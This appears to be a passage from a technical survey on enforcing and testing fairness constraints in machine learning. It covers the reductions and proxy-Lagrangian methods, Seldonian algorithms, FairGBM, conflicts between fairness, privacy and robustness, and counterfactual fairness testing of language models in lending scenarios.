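An equilibrium exists if the learner can choose between A and B at random. If the bank uses A for a random quarter of applicants and B for the rest, the expected gap is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, which is exactly the limit. The error rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 16% = 14.5%, lower than the 16% from using B alone. The main methods of the late 2010s all produce mixtures like this one.

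An applicant whom A would approve and B would refuse has a 25% chance of a loan. Someone with identical finances may get a different answer, and so may the same person on a second application, unless the bank stores the first draw. The limit also holds only for the mixture. If the bank drew one model at the start and used it for everyone, there would be a 25% chance of a gap of 0.20.

Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that random classifiers are often unacceptable in practice, and suggest letting the models vote or averaging them. In the example, B would win every vote and the error rate would return to 16%. With more models, a vote might also break the constraint, because the proof covers only the random mixture. Cotter and colleagues also show that, although training may produce thousands of candidate models, a mixture of at most m + 1 of them is enough for m constraints. Linear programming,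 a standard optimisation method, finds the best mixture.

### Reweighting the applicants

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid gradients of rates by turning the constraint into costs for single decisions. For demographic parity, refusing someone costs 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. Approving someone from group a costs

(1 if they would default, otherwise 0) + λₐ/pₐ − (sum of λ over all groups).

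Here pₐ is the group's share of applicants. The penalty λₐ is positive when the method pushes the group's approval rate down and negative when it pushes the rate up. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the model approves green applicants too often, and the penalties are 0.1 for green and 0 for purple. Approving a green applicant then adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the loss, and approving a purple one subtracts 0.1.

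| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Label and weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, would repay | 0.1 | 1 | approve, 0.9 |
| Green, would default | 1.1 | 0 | refuse, 1.1 |
| Purple, would repay | −0.1 | 1 | approve, 1.1 |
| Purple, would default | 0.9 | 0 | refuse, 0.9 |

The label is the cheaper decision, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can now train on the data without knowing anything about fairness. The full method repeats this:

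1. Train a classifier on the weighted examples.
2. Measure each group's approval rate and increase the penalties on the constraints that the classifier breaks.
3. Compute new weights and train again.
4. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount, and use a random mixture of all the classifiers trained so far.

The method needs each person's group during training but not when the bank uses the model. Its proof assumes that the learning algorithm always finds the best classifier for the given weights, which practical algorithms can't guarantee.

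Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Compas data, law school data and two census datasets, one of them Dutch. Nearly every approach they tried, including older ones, greatly reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch data. The method matched or beat the others overall. Hardt and colleagues' technique, which adjusts a finished model's scores separately for each group, came closest. It brought the gaps on test data close to zero but sometimes made more errors, and it requires knowing each person's group at decision time.

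The proof also covers new data. It allows the gap to be larger on new applicants than on the training data, by a margin roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a group's number of training examples. The margin for a group with 100 examples is therefore about ten times that for a group with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

Even if the rates are equal, an average over a group guarantees little to any one person in it, as *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) points out. The paper considers people who face many decisions, such as a pupil who applies to many schools. It extends the reductions method so that almost everybody has nearly the same error rate, averaged over the decisions made about them. The guarantee applies to new people and new decisions if the training data contain enough of both. It would not help an applicant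 whom a single bank judges once.

### A substitute for one player only

The reductions method trains a new model in every round, which takes a lot of compute for neural networks. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan's *proxy-Lagrangian* works with ordinary gradient steps. The learner needs gradients of the constraint, so it uses a substitute such as the hinge, while the penalty player needs only the size of the violation and counts actual approvals. If the hinge shows a gap but the approval rates are equal, the penalty player lowers the penalty, and the learner stops adjusting the model to close the gap.

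The two players no longer minimise and maximise the same quantity, so an ordinary equilibrium is too hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium still gives a mixture of models that nearly meets the true constraint. The proof requires either that the loss and the substitute are both convex or that there is a way to find the learner's best model directly. Developers who use the method with neural networks do so without this guarantee.

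The researchers trained linear models to recognise high earners in the census data. They required each model to recognise high earners in every protected group at a rate of at least 95% of the overall rate. The table shows how close two of the groups came to that requirement.

| Training method | Test error | Women, training | Women, test | Black people, training | Black people, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
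| No constraint | 14.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 104% | 106% | 105% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

When both players used the hinge, the model overcorrected and made more errors. The proxy-Lagrangian model met the limit exactly on the training data without losing accuracy, but fell slightly below it on the test data.

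### Setting the penalties on separate data

Such small misses are expected, because a model that only just meets a limit on its training data has no margin when it is applied to new people. A large network can miss by much more if it has memorised its training examples. It then makes almost no errors on them for any group, so the error rates look equal and the penalty player has nothing to correct.

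Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, therefore have the learner fit the weights on one half of the data and the penalty player measure violations on the other. A network may have millions of weights, but the penalty player chooses only about one number per constraint, which leaves little room for overfitting. Cotter and colleagues prove that the difference between violations on the penalty player's data and on new data doesn't depend on the size of the model.

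The table shows the largest violation of any constraint on test data, with the error rate in brackets. The figures are averages over 100 runs of a practical version of the method that the proof doesn't cover.

| Task | No constraint | One dataset for both players | Separate datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with high crime | 0.300 (14.2%) | 0.022 (17.3%) | none (19.9%) |
| Matching business listings | 0.278 (15.6%) | 0.073 (22.2%) | 0.072 (22.1%) |
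| Census income | 0.075 (15.6%) | 0.011 (15.6%) | 0.005 (16.9%) |
| Reoffending (Compas) | 0.046 (35.3%) | 0.038 (35.3%) | 0.004 (37.8%) |

For the Compas data, the researchers chose an oversized network to show the effect of overfitting. Without the constraint, its training violation was only 0.004, so adding the constraint on the same data changed almost nothing. Enforcing the constraint on a separate dataset reduced the test violation from 0.038 to 0.004. The error rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, probably in part because the learner had only half as many examples.

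Using separate data didn't help with the business listings, which had 19 constraints: one for each of 16 countries and three about chains and small businesses. The models violated some of these constraints even on the data used to enforce them.

### The right to return nothing

All these methods return a model whether or not it meets the constraint on new data. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a different rule in 2019. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour g and an acceptable chance of failure δ, and the training algorithm a must satisfy

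Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the model it produces from data D. The researchers call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Their versions work in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate model that seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

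Suppose a bank will accept a gap of at most 0.10 in approval rates, in either direction, with δ = 5%. On the held-out data, the candidate model approves 30% of green applicants and 26% of purple ones, a gap of 0.04. With 1,000 applicants per group, the standard error of that gap is about 0.020.

If the bank allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, the upper bound is 0.04 + 1.96 × 0.020, or about 0.079, which is below 0.10, so the algorithm returns the model. This calculation is in effect a t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. That is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption but gives a wider margin, here √(ln 40/n) for n applicants per group.

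| Held-out applicants per group | Upper bound from the t-test | Upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.128 (no solution) | 0.176 (no solution) |
| 1,000 | 0.079 (model returned) | 0.101 (no solution) |
| 2,000 | 0.068 (model returned) | 0.083 (model returned) |

The observed gap is the same in every row, so whether the bank gets a model depends only on the amount of evidence. Without a model, the bank can keep its existing lending rule, if that rule is acceptable, or collect more data. If it adjusts the candidate model instead, it needs new applicants for the next test, as after any repair.

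The 5% limits how often the algorithm returns a bad model, but the share of returned models that are bad can be higher. If every candidate had a true gap just above 0.10, the test would still pass a few per cent of them, and all of those would exceed the 0.10 limit.

Thomas and colleagues first predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a page by the same research group, the difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within the chosen limit of 0.05 and always found a solution.

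In another experiment, algorithms predicted which students would have a grade average above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn, the library that implements Agarwal and colleagues' method, and another well-known method each broke the limit too often for at least one definition. Neither guarantees staying within a limit with a stated probability, so this result shows the value of the held-out test more than a flaw in their training.

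The researchers also simulated insulin treatment for diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. In 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such doses. It kept the original treatment until it had enough data to support a better one, which took between one and five months.

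### Boosted trees and current libraries

Banks often use *gradient-boosted decision trees*, which do very well on tables of data. These models add up small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) adapts the proxy-Lagrangian to these models. Each new tree reduces the loss plus a penalty based on a smooth substitute for the true rates, which is log(1 + eˢ) for approvals. FairGBM then uses the true rates to adjust the penalties.

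With boosting, the random mixture also needs little extra memory. A mixture of 100 neural networks takes up 100 times the memory of one network, but a 100-tree boosted model already contains the models from earlier rounds, since its first 50 trees are the model from round 50. FairGBM can therefore draw a random number for each applicant and use only that many trees. Developers can instead use all the trees for everyone, which often works about as well but loses the theoretical guarantee.

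The researchers compared the tools on 1.6 million newer US census records. The task was again to recognise high earners, and the constraint was equal opportunity for men and women. On their fairness scale, 100% means equal rates for both groups.

| Method | Fairness on test data | Accuracy on test data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 74.6% | 81.1% | 1× |
| Reductions (Fairlearn) | 93.8% | 81.6% | 21.7× |
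| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 2.1× |

A second test used over 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank could wrongly block at most 5% of honest customers, and the constraint was to block honest customers of different ages at similar rates. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud with 87.5% fairness. A version of the reductions method that returns a single model reached 98.4% fairness but caught only 23.7% of the fraud. The version that returns a mixture was unusable because it gives only yes-or-no answers, and the bank needs scores to set a cutoff that meets the 5% limit.

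These methods remain in use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias-reduction software, describes the reductions method in version 0.6.1 of another library, AIF360. A user who sets the allowed difference to 0.05 may get a gap of up to 0.10 between two groups, because the method compares each group with the overall rate, and one group can be 0.05 above it while another is 0.05 below. Google's library for the proxy-Lagrangian works only with neural networks, according to Cruz and colleagues.

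*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the Seldonian approach by applying its held-out test to language model training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a model it has trained but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. A bank could run the same test on a model it had bought, but only to accept or reject the model.

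### When the applicants change

Every guarantee so far assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. Suppose a loan model approves 50% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, whatever their race. If half of each racial group is salaried, both groups have a 30% approval rate. Then a large employer closes, and only a fifth of purple applicants are salaried. The model has not changed, but their approval rate falls to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. The gap between the groups is now 0.12, above the bank's limit of 0.10.

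*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applied an income classifier trained on US state data from 2014 to data from 2018. The change in population could make the classifier both less accurate and less fair.

One option is to include the expected change in the test. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for changes in a population's demographic make-up. The user states the new proportions, or a range for each, and the algorithm returns a model only if it can establish with confidence that the model will be fair under them. In the loan example, if the bank expects between 20% and 60% of purple applicants to be salaried, their approval rate could range from 18% to 34%. The gap could then reach 0.12, so the bank should reject the model before the employer closes.

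Other methods assume a limit on the total size of the change without specifying its cause. *Fairness Transferability* bounds how much a group fairness violation can grow when the population shifts by no more than a given amount. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bounds a model's loss on any fair population within a set distance of the training data. If the training data are very unfair, there may be no fair population that close, so the method can't give a certificate. *FairDP* (2023) reports that its fairness certificates still held under artificial changes to the relationship between group and outcome, but only up to a certain size.

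All these replies require someone to say in advance how much the population might change. A bank that can't say this has to keep testing the model on new applicants. If it receives 200 applications from each group a month and the gap is still 0.04, it needs three months of data before the model can pass the t-test again.

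## Does enforcing one constraint weaken another?

Enforcing one constraint can make another harder to meet, because each training method changes how much influence particular records have on the weights. A bank that wants its loan model to be fair, robust and private therefore can't assume that combining a training method for each property will give it all three.

### Privacy costs small groups more

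Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested how the clipping and noise in DP-SGD affect accuracy on a small group. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with about 6,000 examples of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8. Ordinary training gave 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them.

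A random batch of 256 pictures contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. After each picture's gradient is clipped to length 1, the gradients for a common digit can add up to 28 in a shared direction, while those for the 8s can add up to only two or three. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is about 3% of the common digit's total but roughly a third of the 8s' total. Clipping also shortens the 8s' gradients more, because a network that has seen few 8s makes larger errors on them.

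With DP-SGD, a gender classifier trained on photographs of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces also lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. Group size is not the only factor, though, since a classifier of plants and animals did well on reptiles, a fairly small class, with or without DP-SGD.

Larger batches narrowed the gap but increased ε, and longer training didn't close it. The usual remedy is to give a small group's records extra weight, but this conflicts with the privacy proof. If the bank counts each purple applicant five times, one person can change the sum of the gradients by 5C instead of C, so the bank needs five times as much noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

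### Fairness and robustness pull the boundary apart

Adversarial training can also treat classes unequally, even when every class has the same number of examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without adversarial training, using attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Class | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
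|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Cats, already the hardest of these classes, lost the most accuracy on ordinary pictures and gained the least robustness. "Fairness" here means similar accuracy for different kinds of picture, but Xu and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could likewise protect some ethnic groups less well than others.

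They explain the effect with two bell curves of different widths. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, use the same setting to study what happens when a developer enforces equal error rates. Suppose a classifier reduces each picture to one number x and answers "cat" if x is above a cutoff. For cars, x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cats vary more, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The classes are equally common, and an attacker can move x by 0.5 in either direction. Tran and colleagues' formulas then give three different cutoffs:

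| Aim | Cutoff | Errors on cars | Errors on cats | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 26.8% |
| Fewest ordinary errors | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 23.0% |

An attack succeeds by pushing pictures across the cutoff, so it does the most harm when many pictures lie close to the cutoff. The cars are packed together, so the most robust cutoff is closer to the cats than the most accurate one is. Equalizing the error rates requires moving the cutoff the other way, toward the tightly packed cars. Tran and colleagues prove that the three cutoffs always come in this order if one class is more spread out than the other and neither the difference in spread nor the attack is too large.

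The theorem covers simple classifiers in which the protected groups are the classes themselves. To see whether neural networks behave similarly, the researchers trained them to classify photographs of faces by ethnicity, a task they acknowledge is ethically dubious, with a penalty for unequal error rates. The penalty made the error rates more equal but moved the pictures closer to the decision boundary on average. Errors caused by small changes to correctly classified pictures were up to 9% higher than in the network trained without the penalty. Even with adversarial training, a stronger fairness penalty reduced the distance to the boundary.

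The loss function caused part of the harm to robustness. Ordinary losses keep growing as a wrong answer gets further from the decision boundary, so a few bad mistakes in one group can move the boundary a long way. Tran and colleagues capped the loss at 1, which reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

### Small groups give an attacker leverage

Fairness constraints can also help someone who tampers with the training data. Suppose a bank has 10,000 records, including 100 purple applicants who defaulted, and its model approves 10 of those 100. An attacker adds 100 more purple defaulters whose finances looked excellent, and the model approves all of them. The added records are only about 1% of the data but raise the approval rate among purple defaulters from 10% to 55%. Ordinary training can leave these 100 extra mistakes in place, but training for equalised odds has to close the new gap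 between purple and green defaulters, perhaps by approving more green defaulters or refusing purple applicants who would repay.

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested such attacks on models that predict reoffending from the Compas data. The attacker could add records equal to 10% of the original data, but only real records with their true labels. The table shows the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants on untampered test data.

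| Limit on the gap in training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Under attack, the models with the strictest constraints were the least fair. Most of the records the attack added belonged to the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. The unconstrained models barely fitted these records and got nearly all of them wrong, while the constrained models partly fitted them and became less accurate on everyone else.

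The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data and the type of model. The researchers had also removed hard-to-predict records from the clean data and let the attacker use them. But adding hard records at random raised the gap only to 0.13 for the model with a limit of 0.01, so most of the damage came from choosing them carefully.

### Robust models can reveal more

Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable around its training examples, but this stability may not extend to new ones. An attacker can use the difference to infer whether an example was in the training set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD correctly classified 96.08% of its training pictures under attack, but only 46.61% of new pictures. Guessing that a picture was in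 the training set whenever the network withstood the attack would be right about 74.7% of the time.

Song and colleagues' best attack on this network used its confidence on the altered pictures and was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for their best attack on an ordinarily trained network. All six defences they tested increased the risk, including three that train networks for provable robustness. These accuracies are averages, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

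The evidence on whether fairness constraints make membership inference easier is mixed. Chang and Shokri found that they did, mainly in decision trees. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, later trained more than 400 neural networks on photographs of faces and found that fairness training made existing attacks less effective. It lowered the networks' confidence on most of their training pictures, which left those attacks with less information to use.

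But Tian and colleagues then designed an attack that compares a network's predictions before and after the fairness repair. The repair shifts predictions differently for training pictures than for others, so the comparison reveals more about which pictures were used in training than either network does alone. A bank that replaces an unfair model could expose its customers to this attack if someone had saved the old model's answers.

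### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Cummings and colleagues showed in 2019 that differential privacy can rule out exact fairness, in the sense of exactly equal error rates. The reason is easiest to see when δ = 0, because changing one record then cannot reduce a model's probability from a positive number to zero. Any dataset can be turned into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time, so every model that the algorithm might produce from one dataset must also be possible for all the others. An algorithm that guarantees exact equality on its training data can therefore produce only models with equal error rates on every possible dataset, and only a model that gives everyone the same answer meets that requirement.

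This is less serious than it sounds, because banks and regulators usually allow small differences between groups. Cummings and colleagues also gave a private algorithm that makes error rates approximately equal across groups with high probability. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) lists methods that combine differential privacy with demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. It treats the uneven loss of accuracy as a separate problem, since a private model can approve two groups at equal rates and still make more mistakes about one of them.

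The conflict in the bell-curve example arises because cats and cars are not equally spread out. If they were, all three cutoffs would be at 1.5, halfway between the means, and the developer wouldn't have to choose. For real pictures, Xu and colleagues showed that some of the inequality came from the training method. Their alternative checks each class on held-out pictures during training. It gives a class more weight if the network makes too many ordinary mistakes on it, and trains on larger changes to that class's pictures if attacks on them succeed too often.

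This method raised accuracy under attack from 17.3% to 30.5% for the worst class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average. Average accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 84.5% to 83.0%, but it rose on a dataset of house numbers. A large gap between classes remained on CIFAR-10. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfying, despite several other attempts to improve it.

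Nobody has shown that the other two conflicts are unavoidable. Chang and colleagues only suspect a fundamental trade-off between fairness and resistance to poisoning. The membership leak that Song and colleagues measured arises largely because the model is more robust on its training images than on new ones, so a training method that closed this gap should also reduce the leak.

### Testing the whole model again

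Some changes improve several properties together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers. Training on more data improved most of these qualities, although it made transformers less robust to attacks. Pre-training on unlabelled images and then fine-tuning the whole network also improved most of them. Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks and to unfamiliar image styles, but lowered accuracy and made it less even across classes. The study did not measure privacy, and equal accuracy across ImageNet classes is weak evidence of fairness to people.

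*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes rules for predicting conflicts between defences without experiments, which would save developers a lot of work. One rule predicts a conflict when one defence relies on a weakness that another removes. For example, an owner's watermark is a backdoor, so a method that removes backdoors may erase it.

Such rules can fail, as when they predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together but experiments showed a conflict. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues confirmed this conflict in *Landseer* (2026), where they tested 11 defences in over 700 combinations on a small CIFAR-10 network. Timing also mattered. Removing outliers from the data before adversarial training improved both defences' results, whereas removing backdoors afterwards caused the conflict. Robustness methods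 also conflicted with differential privacy. Defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. The main results include no fairness methods, and we can't tell from one small network how common these conflicts are elsewhere. Developers can run similar checks on their own models with *Amulet* (2025), a software library for measuring such interactions.

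A bank that retrains its model to fix one violation therefore has to test the other constraints again. After a fairness repair, it should attack the model separately for each group, since accuracy under attack can average 43.6% across classes but be only 17.3% for one of them. After adversarial training, it should repeat the membership tests with altered records as well as the originals. If it switches to DP-SGD, it should compare error rates between groups again, with enough people from the smallest groups to detect a difference.

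Earlier guarantees may not carry over to a retrained model either. A robustness proof applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed, so it does not cover the new ones. The first model's privacy guarantee remains valid, but training the repaired model uses the same people's data again. If the bank trains each model with ε = 3 and someone can query both, the standard guarantee for the pair weakens to ε = 6.

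## Do these tests carry over to large language models?

A bank that has tested its loan model may next want a large language model to read applicants' letters and recommend a decision. The same constraints apply, but they are harder to state and check. With a picture, the tester can let each pixel vary within a small range, but text has no natural measure of distance. Changing "I have repaid my debts" to "I have not repaid my debts" adds one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve the meaning. The model's output may also be a paragraph instead of a class, so the tester has to decide whether two paragraphs are equivalent. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, point out that developers often describe the behaviour they want only in words like "helpful" or "unbiased",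 which are hard to turn into an exact check. One model also serves many tasks, and good results on loan letters are weak evidence about its medical advice.

A language model also usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Even then its answers can vary, partly because of rounding. The same input can therefore pass on one run and fail on another. If a model wrongly refuses a certain letter once in 10,000 runs, a few test runs will almost certainly miss the fault, but a million such letters would produce about 100 wrong refusals.

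### One letter, two names

Suppose the prompt contains a letter about the applicant's income, savings and requested loan, signed "Emily Baker", and asks for a one-word answer, "approve" or "refuse". The tester makes a second version signed "Lakisha Baker" and changes nothing else. Americans tend to associate the first names with white and Black women respectively. For an ordinary loan model, two different answers would prove a violation. Here they might be chance, so the constraint has to compare probabilities:

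Pr(h(a, z) = 1) = Pr(h(a′, z) = 1).

The tester runs each version 100 times, in a new conversation each time. The model approves Emily 70 times and Lakisha 55 times. The test for comparing two approval rates gives

z = (0.70 − 0.55) / √(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.19.

If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level.

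Many studies instead report a *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes when only the protected attribute does. If the true approval rates are 70% and 55%, the answers for Emily and Lakisha differ in 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 48% of pairs. But two runs of Emily's own letter differ in 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% of pairs, and two runs of Lakisha's in 49.5%. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call this self-disagreement the *instability floor* and show that

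expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − p′)²,

where p and p′ are the two approval rates. In the example, the floors average 45.75%, and the 15-point gap adds only 0.15², or 2.25 percentage points. A high flip rate may therefore be pure chance, and a flip rate close to the floor can hide a serious bias.

The floor can be large. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a clinical agent 16 invented patients and ran each case ten times without changing anything. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A majority vote over five answers reduced the floor by 39% for the main model. At temperature 0, three of the four models that the researchers ran themselves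 gave the same decisions on every run, but a model hosted by a vendor did not. A tester therefore has to measure the floor on the system the bank will use.

One letter can't show how the model treats applicants in general, and running every letter 100 times is expensive. The tester can look for an overall bias by running many letters once with each name. Suppose the answers differ for 70 of 400 letters, and the model approves only Emily in 46 of these and only Lakisha in 24. If the name made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This calculation, *McNemar's test*, can miss a model that favours Emily in some letters and Lakisha in equally many others. The tester should also try many names, because the model may react to something about "Emily" other than race.

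### Why published rates run from 5% to 99%

Published violation rates vary widely, largely because researchers compare answers in different ways. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models that grade call-centre staff by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee greeted the customer. They changed details in 3,000 real transcripts, such as the employee's name, religion or manner of speaking. The flip rate, or share of answers that changed, ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across the models, and adding information about past performance raised it to as much as 16.4%. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. These rates fall within the range of floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured on other tasks, so they can't be read as rates of discrimination without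 a baseline.

Longer answers are harder to compare, so *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) compares their tone. The tool fills 15 templates with attributes such as religion, occupation and income, then varies them, including extremes such as no children or many children. A small classifier labels the emotion in each answer, such as happy, sad or angry, and an unexpected change of label counts as a violation. *GenFair* reports violations in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, compared with 54% and 51% for plain templates, and 39% and 36% for ASTRAEA, an older tool that builds sentences from grammar rules.

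Some of GenFair's rules would flag a sensible answer. In one example, the source text describes a male nurse who is recognised for exceptional care, and the follow-up describes a female nurse who is *not* recognised for it, so the tone of the reply should change. Srinivasan and Abdel used one answer per prompt and report no count of false alarms, so the 73% doesn't show how often GPT-4 was unfair.

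*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest failure rates, using a tool called CAFFE. CAFFE starts from 1,508 known stereotypes and uses a language model to write pairs of prompts about them. In one pair, one prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the other is about how it affects the lives of straight men. CAFFE then measures the similarity of the two answers and counts a score below 0.9 as a violation. GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and a small Mistral model had failure rates between 71% and 99%, depending on the task.

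These figures depend heavily on how CAFFE measures similarity. Parziale and colleagues compared three measures on 10,858 pairs. Latent semantic analysis, which relies on which words tend to occur together, flagged 75% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 93% for Llama 2. A measure based on the language model BERT flagged fewer than 10% for either model. The researchers chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs, but some of the extra flags may be false alarms. A good answer about gay men's lives, for example, should differ from one about straight men's. The researchers acknowledge that not every difference is unfair, and leave the final judgement to a human tester. A useful check would be to send the same prompt twice and see how often the two answers score below 0.9 for similarity.

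The best of these designs have the model make a decision, measure how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated, and test the direction of the differences. Researchers have begun to do some of this. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses multiple-choice questions about combinations such as race and gender, and repeats each question in a pilot sample 20 times to measure consistency.

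### Models that look things up

Many companies connect a language model to a *retriever*, which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. The retriever can introduce its own bias. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added each of 21 demographic descriptions to each of 100 texts whose sentiment a model had to classify. The retriever fetched four online comments per text from a collection in which people had labelled the toxic ones.

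Adding a description changed the number of toxic comments among the four in 28.5% of the 2,100 cases. The model's final classification changed in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on which of three small models the researchers used. Descriptions of race accounted for nearly half of the changes at both stages. That share depends partly on how many of the 21 descriptions mentioned race, so race may not have had the strongest effect per description.

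Oliveira and colleagues conclude that retrieval was the main cause of the changed answers. The matching patterns are suggestive, but running the same models without the retriever would be a stronger test. Adding neutral words of the same length would also help, since a search engine may return different results after any change to the query.

### Language models against ordinary classifiers

When the model's output is a decision, an auditor can compare approval rates between groups as before. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, did this for the census data, Compas and a set of credit records. They turned each person's record into a sentence and asked GPT-4o mini for a prediction. They compared eight ways of making the language model fairer with eight conventional methods that train on the full data. Most of the language model methods involved choosing which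 16 examples to put in the prompt.

On Compas, without examples or any fairness method, the language model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 61 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 29 points for ordinary classifiers. With fairness methods, the gap averaged 39 points for the language model and 12 for the classifiers. Across all tasks, the gap was 48% smaller with conventional methods than with language-model methods, and accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. The overall result was the same with GPT-5 and three other models from 2025. On the census data, conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Training the language model on all the data made it competitive, but not significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

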